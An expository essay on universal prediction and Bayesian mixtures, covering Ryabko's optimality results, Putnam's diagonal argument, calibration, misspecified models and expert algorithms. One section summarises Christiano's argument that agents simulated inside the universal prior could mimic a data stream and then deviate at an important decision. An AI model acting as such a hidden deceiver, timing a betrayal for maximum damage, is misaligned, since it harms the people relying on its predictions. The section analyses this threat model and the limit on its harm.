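For every infinite sequence, there is a possible predictor that predicts every symbol correctly. These predictors form an uncountable set, and a mixture can give positive weight to only countably many predictors. Daniil Ryabko has studied how well mixtures can perform compared with the predictors in an arbitrary set C, which may be uncountable. The results depend on whether the source of the data belongs to C.

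Ryabko (2019) proves in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* that for every set C of sources and every predictor ρ, some mixture of countably many members of C predicts almost as well as ρ on every source in C. After n symbols, the mixture's expected total loss exceeds ρ's by at most 8 log₂ n plus terms of order log log n. For a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits.

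It follows that, as the number of symbols grows, some mixture achieves the lowest possible worst-case excess loss per symbol over a forecaster who knows the source. If C is the set of all coins, this excess tends to zero. It stays positive if C contains, for example, all sources whose probabilities change frequently, at arbitrary times and in arbitrary ways, because no predictor can anticipate the changes.

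The proof selects the members of the mixture one at a time, for a fixed length n and number b. Each source μ in C has a set of strings of length n to which it gives about 2^b times the probability that ρ gives them. The first source chosen is the one whose set has the largest total probability under ρ. Each later choice is the source whose set adds the most probability under ρ to what is already covered. These additions don't overlap and never increase, so the l-th is at most 1/l. After l choices, the uncovered part of any μ's set therefore has probability below 1/l under ρ, and below about 2^b/l under μ. After roughly n · 2^b choices, its probability under μ is below 1/n.

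If the l-th choice has a weight of about 1/l, the weights increase the loss by at most b bits plus a term of order log n. But for each covered string, some chosen source assigns about 2^b times the probability that ρ does, which offsets the b bits. Combining the mixtures for all values of n and b adds further terms of order log n.

This is an existence result whose construction starts from a good predictor ρ. In *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, Ryabko (2018) calls finding a general way to construct the weights perhaps the most important remaining step towards applications. He also proves that a constant cannot replace the logarithmic term in general, because for some sets C there is a predictor against which every mixture's regret grows without limit, though possibly very slowly.

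### When every mixture fails

If the source can lie outside C, every mixture of C's members may be far from optimal. Ryabko constructs an example with three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. Each sequence of zeros and ones in which the frequency of ones approaches 1/3 at a specified rate has its own expert. As long as the data matches the expert's sequence, the expert assigns probability 1/3 to a 1 and 2/3 to a 0. After the first mismatch, it predicts 2 forever.

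On its own sequence, an expert loses 0.918 bits per symbol on average. A coin with bias 1/3 is not one of the experts, but it has the same average loss on every expert's sequence. A single predictor that mixes the coin with a few simple alternatives has average regret that tends to zero against every expert, on any source.

A mixture of the experts does much worse. When the data is x₁…xₙ, only the experts whose sequences begin with x₁…xₙ have not made a mismatch. The mixture therefore gives this string the coin's probability multiplied by the total starting weight of those experts. When the coin generates the sequence, each factor adds at least 0.918 bits per symbol to the loss on average. The starting weights add at least this much because they define a probability measure over sequences, and no such measure can have a lower expected loss on the coin's output than the coin itself. Over 1,000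 symbols, the mixture loses about 1,837 bits and the coin only 918. Assigning equal probabilities to all three symbols would give a loss of 1,585 bits.

Ryabko argues that other methods of combining these experts fail for the same reason. Each expert already gives its own sequence a very low probability, which leaves no room for the added penalty of selecting that expert. He recommends choosing a set of hypotheses large enough to contain the source, even if no predictor can then reduce the average excess loss to zero.

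Such a failure requires an uncountable set of experts, because a countable mixture has constant regret against each of its members. M's guarantee is therefore unaffected. Most of the experts in Ryabko's example are non-computable, so M's bound does not cover them. Even so, M's average regret against every expert also tends to zero, because its mixture includes the coin and the simple alternatives.

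For some sets of competitors, no predictor can match every member on all data. The stationary processes are one such set, even though M's expected average error tends to zero when a stationary process generates the data. Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases*, proves this by constructing a stationary process for each infinite binary sequence t. The process prints the symbol "a", then the first symbol of t, the second, and so on. After each symbol it continues with probability 2/3 and otherwise starts again from "a". If the data is t, this process eventually gives each correct symbol a probability of about 2/3, for a loss of 0.585 bits per symbol. But for any predictor, an adversary can build a binary sequence on which the predictor loses at least one bit per symbol.

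A predictor's probabilities for all binary strings of length n add up to at most 1, so it can give a probability of 2^(−0.585n) or more to at most 2^(0.585n) of them. For n = 100, this is about one in three trillion strings. The limit does not apply to the stationary processes collectively, because each can give a high probability to a different string.

A predictor can compete with all finite-memory processes, in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of previous ones. Ryabko shows that a mixture of the processes with rational probabilities is enough, because these processes approximate all the others arbitrarily closely. With suitable weights this mixture is computable, so M dominates it. On any source, M's long-run average loss is therefore no higher than that of any finite-memory predictor, even one with non-computable probabilities.

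## What can an adversary who knows the predictor do to it?

An adversary who knows M can make M's best guess wrong at every step. However, M's log loss on the resulting sequence exceeds that of coin-flipping by at most a constant, and its probabilities approach 1/2. Computable predictors fare worse, because an adversary can defeat them with a computable sequence.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument against computable predictors in 1963. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a function that measures how strongly any evidence confirms any prediction. Putnam treated such a function as the design of a learning machine and set two conditions. The machine must be computable, and if the data follows a computable rule, the probability the machine gives to the correct next symbol must eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Putnam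 proved that no machine meets both conditions.

The proof uses any given computable predictor to construct a sequence that it predicts badly. The adversary computes the predictor's probability that the first bit is 1. If this is above 1/2, the adversary makes the first bit 0, and otherwise makes it 1. The adversary then chooses each later bit by the same rule, after showing the predictor all the earlier bits. A program can carry out these steps, so the sequence is computable. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per symbol. A competitor that runs the adversary's program has zero loss.

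An adversary that can only approximate the predictor's probabilities may never establish whether one of them is exactly 1/2. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg therefore lets the adversary choose a bit whose probability is not significantly above 1/2, which does almost as much damage.

The resulting sequence can be very simple, as it is for Laplace's rule. The rule first gives 1 a probability of 1/2, and the adversary prints 1. The probability of another 1 is now 2/3, so the adversary prints 0. That brings the probability back to 1/2, and the adversary prints 1 again. The sequence continues as 101010…. After 1,000 symbols, Laplace's rule has lost about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 bits lost by a predictor that always assigns probability 1/2.

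Putnam's own version did not require the machine to be fully computable. It required only that, for any computable rule and any history, one can compute how many further confirming symbols will push the probability of the next one above 1/2. An adversary can therefore compute how many ones will make the machine expect another, print that many, then print a 0 and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, and the machine predicts it wrongly infinitely often.

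Carnap replied that an inductive method need not detect every computable rule. He accepted only "laws of finite span", in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. Putnam's example of a law outside this class was that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. His restriction escapes the theorem because a computable mixture of finite-memory processes learns every law of finite span, and the sequence that defeats it follows a computable law of some other kind. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods can establish the prime-number law, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to establish it too.

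Putnam also thought that scientists can escape the argument by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that agrees with all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true computable rule, this method eventually accepts it for good. Sterkenburg objects in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that the method needs a source of hypotheses. If a program generates them, the program and the method together form a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument defeats it. If no program could generate them, the method depends on non-computable help, and Carnap's functions could use the same help.

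The adversary's program consists of the predictor's program and a short instruction to choose the opposite bit, so the sequence it produces is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. Legg concludes that a predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits must itself have a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more. Legg also constructs such a predictor with a complexity of about 1,021 bits plus a constant. More computing time doesn't help the predictor, because the adversary needs almost no extra time to reverse each predicted bit.

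### The sequence built against M

The same construction works against M, but the resulting sequence is not computable. The adversary always chooses the bit M gives less weight, so M's weight on the first n bits is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Leike and Hutter (2015) use a nearly identical sequence in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* to prove that M is not computable. If M were computable, the sequence would be too, and dominance would then keep M's weight on the first n bits above a fixed positive number for every n, contradicting the 2⁻ⁿ bound.

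Dominance also limits how far M's weight can fall below 2⁻ⁿ. If the fair coin's description takes 10 bits, M's weight on the first n bits is at least 2⁻¹⁰ · 2⁻ⁿ. M's total log loss on the adversary's sequence is therefore between n and n + 10 bits.

This leaves little room for any single prediction to differ from 1/2. Let aₜ be the probability that M gives to the bit that the adversary chooses at step t. It is never above 1/2, and the product of the numbers 2aₜ never falls below 2⁻¹⁰. Since 1 − 2aₜ ≤ −ln(2aₜ),

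Σ (1/2 − aₜ) ≤ ½ · 10 · ln 2 ≈ 3.47,

over the entire infinite sequence. M can give the chosen bit a probability below 0.4 at most 34 times, and aₜ converges to 1/2. The other bit's probability lies between aₜ and 1 − aₜ, so it converges to 1/2 as well. M ends up wrong at every step by a vanishing margin.

The adversary's sequence also has the statistical properties of fair coin flips. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a measure μ if it passes every effective statistical test for μ, such as the test that ones have the right long-run frequency. Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, state Levin's equivalent criterion, that M's weight on the first n symbols never exceeds some fixed constant times μ's probability for them. The adversary's sequence meets this criterion for a fair coin with a constant of 1, so in the long run half of its bits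 are ones and each of the four possible pairs of bits makes up a quarter of all pairs. Any computable regularity in the data would have helped M, because the mixture contains a predictor that exploits it.

An adversary can produce a random sequence without contradicting every prediction. In *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik set the nth bit to 0 if this keeps M's weight on the first n bits at or below 2⁻ⁿ, and to 1 otherwise. The weight on the previous bits is at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ, so if adding a 0 would take more than 2⁻ⁿ of it, less than 2⁻ⁿ is left for a 1. The weight therefore stays within the limit at every step, which makes the sequence random by Levin's criterion. In the long run, half of its bits are ones, even though the rule chooses 0 whenever the limit allows.

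### What the adversary has to know

An adversary who sees M's two probabilities before each bit only has to compare them. If it must work them out itself, it needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts. A program can approximate M's weight on a string from below, so the adversary can ask the oracle whether the approximation will ever exceed 0.3, then 0.35, and so on, until it knows the weight as accurately as it wants.

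If M gives the two bits exactly equal weight, the adversary cannot confirm this by computing the weights to any finite accuracy. It can instead accept the first bit whose probability it can show to be below 1/2. Such a bit always exists, because some programs print the history and then stop, so the two probabilities add up to less than 1. The weight M gives the sequence still at least halves at every step. But when both probabilities are below 1/2, the adversary may pick the likelier bit, in which case M's best guess is right.

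Giving the predictor a halting oracle as well does not solve the problem, because the diagonal argument works again at that level. If an adversary has no oracle, cannot see M's predictions and follows a 500-bit program, its sequence is computable and M loses at most 500 bits in total. The adversary would cause more loss over a long sequence by flipping a fair coin, because no predictor can have an expected log loss below one bit per flip. M therefore loses at least n bits on average over n flips. If the coin can be described in 10 bits, even an adversary who knows everything about M can make it lose at most n + 10 bits on a sequence of n bits.

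### The ceiling on harm

Because the regret bound holds on every sequence, even an adversary with unlimited computing power cannot make M's log loss on n bits exceed n by more than a constant. But the adversary can make every one of M's best guesses wrong by always picking the bit that M considers less probable. In a million steps, M is then wrong a million times, while someone who guesses 0 every time is wrong only about half a million times, because half of the bits are ones in the long run. M's regret in wrong guesses therefore grows by about one for every two bits. Randomising the guesses removes most of this regret. If M draws each guess from its stated probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, and the adversary must commit to its bit before the draw, the expected number of wrong guesses in a million steps is at most 500,004.

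Dominance also limits how much M can lose after a long run of successful predictions. For each n, there is a semimeasure that agrees with M on the first n symbols and then gives each possible next symbol probability 1/2 at every step. The sum of these semimeasures, weighted by 2^(−K(n)), is lower semicomputable, so M dominates it. After any history of n symbols, M therefore loses at most m + K(n) bits plus a constant on the next m symbols.

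With m = 1, this limits the loss on a single symbol to K(n) bits plus a constant. Hutter and Muchnik report that a 1 after n zeros reaches this limit, because its probability under M is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. The adversary has to wait to inflict a loss of this size, and M loses almost nothing while the adversary prints zeros.

Smaller mixtures lack this protection. If an alternating pattern breaks after 1,000 bits, a mixture of that pattern and a fair coin loses about 999 bits. M loses at most about 17 bits plus a constant, because it always gives some weight to programs that follow the pattern for exactly 1,000 bits and then break it.

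### Calibration

Forecasters often judge their probabilities by calibration, meaning how well they match observed frequencies. If it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated. But a forecaster can be calibrated without having learned anything. On the sequence 101010…, someone who always gives a probability of 1/2 that the next digit is 1 is perfectly calibrated.

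In 1985 David Oakes proved that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence, and Philip Dawid gave a short argument for the same conclusion. The adversary sees each forecast before choosing the next bit, and chooses 1 if the forecast probability of a 1 is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. All the forecasts below 1/2 are then followed by ones, and all the others by zeros. At least one of these two groups is infinite, and in that group the frequency of ones differs from the average forecast by at least 1/2. The argument doesn't require the forecaster to be computable, so it covers normalised M. If the forecaster is computable, the adversary can calculate the forecasts instead of seeing them, so the sequence is computable too.

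How badly M fails on the sequence built against it depends on how one groups its forecasts. The forecasts converge to 1/2, so eventually they all lie between 0.49 and 0.51. If that whole range is one group, half of the bits are ones, as forecast. But if the range is split at 1/2, the bits are all ones where the forecast is just below 1/2 and all zeros where it is just above. In 2004 Sham Kakade and Dean Foster showed that the impossibility result depends on this sharp boundary. If a calibration test treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, some deterministic method passes it on every sequence.

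Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a different solution in 1998, which keeps the sharp boundaries but randomises the forecasts. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts and bits, but it must choose the next bit before the forecaster draws the next forecast. Suppose the forecaster chooses between 0.49 and 0.51 by a hidden coin flip. The adversary can no longer output a 1 whenever the forecast is 0.49 and a 0 whenever it is 0.51, so over many such steps the frequency of ones is about the same after both forecasts. If that frequency is 60%, both forecasts are too low, and the forecaster can correct this by raising later ones.

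A proof by Sergiu Hart shows that some randomised forecasting method is approximately calibrated against every adversary. It fixes the number of steps and allows only forecasts from a finite list, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on. If the forecaster knew the adversary's strategy, including its randomisation probabilities, it could compute the true probability of the next bit at every step and announce the nearest value on the list. Over many steps, the observed frequencies would closely match the forecasts. By the minimax theorem, a player who may randomise in a finite game does as well by committing first as by responding to a known strategy. The forecaster therefore has a randomised method that does as well without knowing the adversary's strategy. A longer list and more steps make the match between forecasts and frequencies as close as desired.

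### Hypotheses that contain agents

In his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the computer scientist Paul Christiano described a different kind of adversary, one that is inside M's mixture and does not produce the data. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. Christiano argues that such beings could work out that someone elsewhere acts on M's predictions. They could then make their program's output match that person's data until an important decision, and then deviate. Critics reply that the beings would have to choose which of countless data streams to imitate, and that spreading their efforts over many streams leaves each one with little weight. Christiano answers that the true hypothesis also needs many bits to specify where in its universe the data comes from, whereas the beings can concentrate on streams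 that matter for important decisions. Nobody can calculate which description is shorter, and the answer may depend on the universal machine.

The regret bound limits the harm even if Christiano is right. Suppose the true source is deterministic and has weight 2⁻³⁰⁰, the beings' program has weight 2⁻²⁹⁰, and the other programs still consistent with the data have negligible weight. When the beings deviate, M gives the correct symbol a probability of about 0.1% and loses 10 bits. Their program, having made a false prediction, then drops out of the mixture. Other programs may deviate in the same way, but M's total loss cannot exceed 300 bits, so it makes at most 300 wrong guesses. The bound does not prevent the beings from choosing when one of those wrong guesses occurs, and that one may do more damage than all the others together.

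## What happens to beliefs and decisions when no hypothesis is true?

When a mixture contains the true source, good predictions and good decisions go together, and the posterior (the updated weights) usually concentrates on the true hypothesis. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) note an exception in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, which is that the data may never separate two hypotheses that predict almost identically. This does not harm prediction. If no hypothesis is true, the posterior, the predictions and the decisions can each go wrong separately.

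### The nearest false hypothesis

Robert Berk proved in 1966 that when the data are independent draws from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses nearest to the source in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem's technical conditions hold for any finite set of hypotheses that each give every possible symbol positive probability. By the law of large numbers, a hypothesis's average log loss converges to that of a forecaster who knows the source, plus the hypothesis's divergence from the source. Each extra bit of total loss halves a hypothesis's weight relative to the others, so the more distant hypotheses lose weight exponentially fast.

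Suppose a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it lands 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.7. The fair coin's divergences from these hypotheses are 0.029 and 0.126 bits per flip, so after 1,000 flips the log-likelihood ratio favors 0.4 by about 96 bits on average. The posterior then puts almost all its weight on 0.4, and the mixture keeps predicting a 1 with probability close to 0.4, although about half of the flips have been ones.

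If two hypotheses are equally close to the true source, the posterior may never settle. Suppose the source is a fair coin, and the only two hypotheses give a 1 probability 1/3 and 2/3, with equal starting weights. Each 1 doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each 0 halves them, so the log-odds in bits equal the number of ones minus the number of zeros, which is a random walk. After 10,000 flips the walk is typically about 100 bits from zero. With probability 93% it is at least 10 bits away, which gives one hypothesis more than 99.9% of the weight. But with probability 1 the walk also returns to zero infinitely often. The posterior therefore concentrates almost entirely on one false hypothesis, then on the other, and keeps switching forever.

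The mixture's loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit, as the regret bound requires, but both hypotheses are poor. Over 10,000 flips the mixture loses about 10,810 bits, against 10,000 for the fair coin. Someone who bets according to the mixture will usually pay nearly 67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the favoured side comes up. The ticket is worth 50 cents, so someone who buys one before every flip loses about $1,600 in total. Equal weights would have given exactly the right prediction, since the average of 1/3 and 2/3 is 1/2, but Bayes's rule makes the weights unequal.

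### Can M's belief swing forever?

M contains the fair coin, which gains about 0.085 bits per flip on both false hypotheses. If the fair coin's description is 100 bits longer than either of theirs on M's universal machine, it overtakes them after about 1,350 flips. Until then, M's belief wanders between 1/3 and 2/3 much as it does in the small mixture. A true source with a long description can therefore produce the same behaviour in M for a limited time.

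The posterior in Solomonoff's mixture M cannot swing between two computable measures forever, even if the source is not computable. For any two such measures, M also contains a predictor that averages their predictions with equal weights at every step, and its log loss is below the average of theirs. If the log-odds between the two measures follow a random walk with steps of roughly constant size, the gap between the predictor's total loss and that average grows in proportion to the number of steps. The difference between the two measures' total losses grows only like the square root of that number, so the predictor eventually has a lower total loss than either measure.

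A more general argument covers swings of every kind. For a computable measure ν and a whole number k, let A_k be the set of sequences on which ν's share of M's weight falls, at some point, below 2^(−k) of its starting value. Under ν, this set has probability at most 2^(−k). Restricting ν to A_k for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adding up the results, gives a lower semicomputable semimeasure, so M dominates it. On a sequence that belongs to every A_k, the ratio of this sum to ν tends to infinity, so ν's share of the weight tends to zero. On any sequence, then, a computable measure either keeps at least some fixed positive fraction of its starting share or has a share that tends to zero. The argument does not cover members of the mixture that are only lower semicomputable.

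M's belief can still fail to settle on any computable measure. On the recursively enumerable set described earlier, which M predicts far better than any computable predictor can, the share of every computable measure tends to zero even though M's average error also tends to zero.

### Low log loss with many wrong guesses

A predictor can also have a low log loss and still guess badly. Suppose one predictor gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9 at 90% of steps and 0.1 at the rest. Its average log loss is 0.469 bits per step, and it guesses wrong 10% of the time. Another predictor has the same loss if it gives the correct bit a probability of 1 at 53.1% of steps and 1/2 at the rest, but it guesses wrong about 23% of the time. If its probabilities at those remaining steps are slightly off 1/2 and an adversary always chooses the less likely bit there, it is wrong 46.9% of the time.

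Each wrong guess adds at least one bit of log loss, so a Bayesian mixture's error rate cannot exceed its average log loss in bits per guess. If the best rule in the mixture errs with frequency μ, the mixture's long-run error rate is therefore at most H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂ (1 − μ). *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007) proves this bound. It also shows that a mixture can guess much worse than its best rule forever, even when the examples are independent draws from a fixed source.

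Grünwald and Langford first published their construction in 2004 under the same title. The task is to guess a binary label from an infinite list of binary features. One good feature is wrong 20% of the time. The others all equal the label on easy examples and are independent coin flips on hard ones. If 70% of examples are hard, each of these features is wrong 35% of the time. Under each hypothesis in the mixture, one particular feature equals the label except for errors that occur at a constant rate, regardless of the other features. None of the hypotheses is true, because on easy examples the agreement among the features reveals the label.

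After 1,000 examples, the good feature's hypothesis has lost about 722 bits. Each other feature has a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ of matching the label on all 700 or so hard examples, so at least one of the first 2⁷⁰⁰ has probably made no errors. If the k-th feature has a starting weight of roughly 1/k, this error-free feature starts about 700 bits behind and loses almost nothing afterwards. It ends about 22 bits ahead of the good feature, but it will be wrong on 35% of new examples.

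More data does not help, because the good feature's loss and the lucky feature's handicap both grow in proportion to the number of examples. So whenever a lucky feature fails, another from further down the list replaces it. Giving the good feature a starting weight of 99.9% does not help either, since this gives it an advantage of only a fixed number of bits.

When the best error rate is 20%, the most probable hypothesis can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 36.1%. Grünwald and Langford prove that the full mixture's error rate can come close to 25.9%, and they suspect it can be as high as that of the most probable hypothesis. The ceiling H(0.2) is 72.2%.

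The data are sufficient to find the good feature. Grünwald and Langford show that a simple rule succeeds, which is to choose the feature with the lowest value of

observed error rate + √((ln(1/w) + ln n) / 2n),

where w is its starting weight and n the number of examples. After 1,000 examples, a good feature with starting weight 1/2 scores 0.26 and the lucky one about 0.50.

This failure is consistent with Berk's theorem, because an infinite set of hypotheses may violate the theorem's conditions. According to Grünwald and Langford, proofs that the posterior converges on the nearest hypothesis typically assume either that the set is simple (finite, for example) or that it contains every average of its members. Adding all the averages here would not solve the problem, because the average nearest to the truth in divergence may give worse guesses than the best single feature.

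### A failure in ordinary regression

The infinite list of features is artificial, but *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) reports a similar failure in linear regression, a standard statistical method that predicts a number y as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. In the main experiment, described fully in a longer first version with the same title (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014), y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise with variance 1/40. Each hypothesis uses anywhere from none of the inputs to all 50, or all 100 in a second run, and assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

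Bayesian inference performed very well on these data. The experimenters then made the assumption about noise false. At each step, a coin flip decided whether to replace the data point with one whose inputs and y were all exactly zero. The remaining points had noise with variance 1/20, which kept the average variance at 1/40. Although the replacement points lay exactly on the correct line, they led the posterior to favour hypotheses with many useless inputs. Averaged over 30 runs, the squared errors in its predictions of y were large, and larger than the posterior implied.

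Since half of the points now carried almost no information, a good method should have needed about twice as much data as before. Standard Bayesian inference needed far more, and recovered later with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, but stress that their experiments do not prove this.

The mixture's log loss was excellent throughout, even lower than that of the best single hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression. It can occur because a mixture can make predictions that none of its members makes. Hypotheses with many inputs and little noise all predict y ≈ 0 when the inputs are zero, as they are at the added points, but their predictions differ elsewhere. Their mixture therefore gives a narrow distribution for y at the added points and a wider one at the others, as if the noise varied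 between points, which no single hypothesis allows. The posterior keeps weight on these hypotheses because they improve the log loss, even though their average is a poor estimate of y.

### Slower updating

One repair keeps the hypotheses but slows down the updating. Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to the data. The modified rule first raises that probability to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. At η = 1 this is Bayes's rule, and at η = 0 the weights never change.

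In the feature example, η = 1/2 halves the good feature's loss from 722 bits to 361 but leaves the lucky feature's 700-bit handicap unchanged, so the good feature now wins easily. A lower rate also keeps the mixture's prediction much closer to 1/2 in the two-hypothesis coin example. At η = 0.01, the log-odds after 10,000 flips are typically about one bit instead of 100, which gives a prediction of about 4/9 or 5/9.

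The best rate depends on the unknown source. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it with a method called SafeBayes, which tries rates from 1 down to 1/256. For each rate, it adds up the expected log loss, at every step, of predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. It then selects the rate with the lowest total. The mixture's own log loss would be the wrong criterion, because hypercompression makes it misleadingly low at rates near 1. In an example with polynomials and 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the regression experiments, it did slightly worse than standard inference when the hypotheses were correct and far better when they were not. But Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in the paper's supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot handle some problems with false hypotheses.

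### A guarantee for wrong guesses

If the aim is to guess correctly, the weights can depend on the number of wrong guesses instead of log loss. Choosing guesses at random according to M's probabilities helps against an adversary but is a poor method in general. If 80% of bits are ones, this method is wrong 32% of the time, while always guessing 1 is wrong only 20% of the time.

Exponential weighting, which computer scientists developed around 1990, does better. It gives each expert a starting weight w, with the starting weights summing to at most 1, and multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η) whenever that expert guesses wrong. At each step, it draws an expert at random in proportion to the current weights and copies that expert's guess. As before, an adversary may know the weights but must commit to its bit before the draw.

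To bound the regret, let pₜ be the probability of a wrong guess at step t. The experts that are wrong have a fraction pₜ of the total weight, so the total is multiplied by 1 − pₜ + pₜe^(−η). As a function of η, the logarithm of this factor starts at 0 with slope −pₜ, and its second derivative is never above 1/4. The logarithm is therefore at most −ηpₜ + η²/8. Adding these up over n steps shows that the logarithm of the final total weight is at most

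−η · (expected wrong guesses) + η²n/8.

The final total is also at least the weight of any single expert, which is w·e^(−ηL) if that expert made L wrong guesses. Combining the two bounds gives

expected wrong guesses − L ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηn/8.

A higher rate makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The regret bound is smallest at η = √(8 ln(1/w)/n), where it equals √(n ln(1/w)/2). For a competitor with a 20-bit description, ln(1/w) is 13.9. Over 10,000 steps, the best rate is then about 0.105 and the regret is at most 263 wrong guesses, compared with a bound of 1,264 at η = 1.

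This tuning requires knowing the competitor's complexity. Setting η = √(8/n), or about 0.028, removes this requirement and gives a bound against every expert at once, but the bound for the 20-bit competitor rises to 525. If n is also unknown, η can decrease gradually as data arrive.

No method can avoid regret of order √n in general. On 10,000 fair coin flips, every method makes 5,000 wrong guesses on average. The better of the two experts "always 0" and "always 1" makes only about 4,960, because one bit usually comes up more often by chance.

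The guarantee is loose when the data are easy to predict. If the 20-bit competitor never errs, M makes at most 20 wrong guesses, far fewer than the 263 the guarantee allows. In 2005 Marcus Hutter and Jan Poland published a method that narrows this gap and works for countably many experts with arbitrary starting weights. It adds a complexity penalty and a random disturbance to each expert's past loss, then follows the expert with the lowest total. Legg and colleagues report that its excess loss is at most of order ln(1/w) + √(L · ln(1/w)), whatever the source. Because the square-root term depends on the best expert's loss L instead of the number of steps n, it is ten times smaller if that expert makes 100 wrong guesses in 10,000 steps than if it is always wrong. Legg and colleagues add that such methods do not estimate probabilities, and that in many practical cases learning the probabilities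 gives better results.

### Opponents who react

These bounds compare the method with each expert on the data that actually occurred. The comparison can mislead if the method's own choices affect the data. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Suppose each loses one point if both cooperate and two if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and a lone cooperator loses three. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates first and then copies the player's previous move.

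In any given round, defecting loses one point fewer than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. An ordinary expert algorithm therefore learns to defect, and the opponent defects in return. Over 1,000 rounds, always defecting loses 1,998 points, compared with 1,000 for always cooperating. The algorithm still has low regret, because regret takes the opponent's actual moves as fixed, and cooperating against an opponent who defects in almost every round would have lost even more.

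Poland and Hutter addressed this problem in a second paper from 2005. Their algorithm lets the chosen expert act for a block of rounds, and the blocks grow longer over time. An expert that cooperates then benefits when the opponent later cooperates, so the algorithm can learn that cooperating is better. Poland and Hutter prove that when the experts include all computable strategies, the algorithm does almost as well, in a certain sense, as any of them. However, its worst-case convergence is very slow.

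## What if the true source is a semimeasure rather than a probability measure?

The sources considered so far always produce another symbol. Now suppose that the source is a monotone machine that may stop. M dominates the machine's semimeasure, so the regret bound holds for as long as the data last, but it is less obvious what M's predictions should converge to. If the machine writes a 0 with probability 0.3, writes a 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops, the right probability for a 1 could be 0.3, or 0.5 given that another symbol arrives. Sterkenburg remarks that it isn't fully clear how to make sense of a predictor's convergence on a semimeasure, and that a source that can stop changes the original problem, in which there is always a next symbol.

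### Runs that never end

One definition covers only the runs that never end. Let ν be the source's semimeasure, p the probability that its output is endless, and ν̄(x) the probability that the output is endless and begins with x. The sum of ν over all extensions of x that have length n falls as n grows and more runs stop. Hölzl and Porter (2019), in *Degrees of Randomized Computability*, explain that the limit of this sum is ν̄(x). An endless output that begins with x must continue with a 0 or a 1, so ν̄(x) = ν̄(x0) + ν̄(x1). The total weight of ν̄ is p, so μ(x) = ν̄(x)/p is a probability measure. It describes the data, given that the run is endless.

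Since ν(x) also counts the runs that write x and stop later, it is at least p · μ(x). Dominance then gives

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · p · μ(x).

The rest of the proof of Solomonoff's theorem works for any probability measure, so the total expected divergence between μ's predictions and M's is at most K(ν) + log₂(1/p) bits. If K(ν) is 20 and p is 1/4, the bound is 22 bits, and the expected total squared error is at most 7.6. M also merges strongly with μ.

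This result goes beyond Solomonoff's theorem because μ may be non-computable even though a program runs the machine. Suppose the machine writes a random first bit. If the bit is 1, it writes zeros forever. If the bit is 0, it runs a random self-delimiting program and writes a zero for each step the program takes, so the output ends if the program halts. A random program halts with probability Ω, so a run that starts with 0 is endless with probability 1 − Ω. Among the endless runs, the first bit is 1 with probability 1/(2 − Ω), a number that no program can compute. Here p is above 1/2, so the possibility that the output ends adds less than one bit to the bound.

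The bound also limits M's own semimeasure loss. If M's two probabilities sum to s at some step, the divergence at that step is log₂(1/s) bits larger than it would be if they were rescaled to sum to 1. Since the missing probability, 1 − s, is at most ln(1/s), its expected total over an endless run is at most 22 ln 2, or about 15.2, so it tends to zero with μ-probability 1.

The source's stopping probability also tends to zero on almost every endless run. A theorem of Paul Lévy implies that, on almost every such run, the probability that the run is endless, given the output so far, tends to 1. The difference between the two candidates for the correct prediction, ν(1 | h) and μ(1 | h), therefore tends to zero on these runs. This result is vacuous for a machine that stops with probability 0.4 at every step, because its probability p of running forever is zero.

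For such a machine, we can instead count the end of the data as a third possible outcome, alongside 0 and 1. M is a weighted sum of semimeasures, so its loss at x is the same weighted sum of their losses. M therefore gives "x and then nothing" at least 2^(−K(ν)) times the probability the source gives it. The total expected divergence over the three outcomes is at most K(ν) bits, whatever p is. But this bound guarantees little when runs are short. A machine that stops with probability 1/2 at every step requires only two predictions on average, and a 20-bit bound allows both to be bad.

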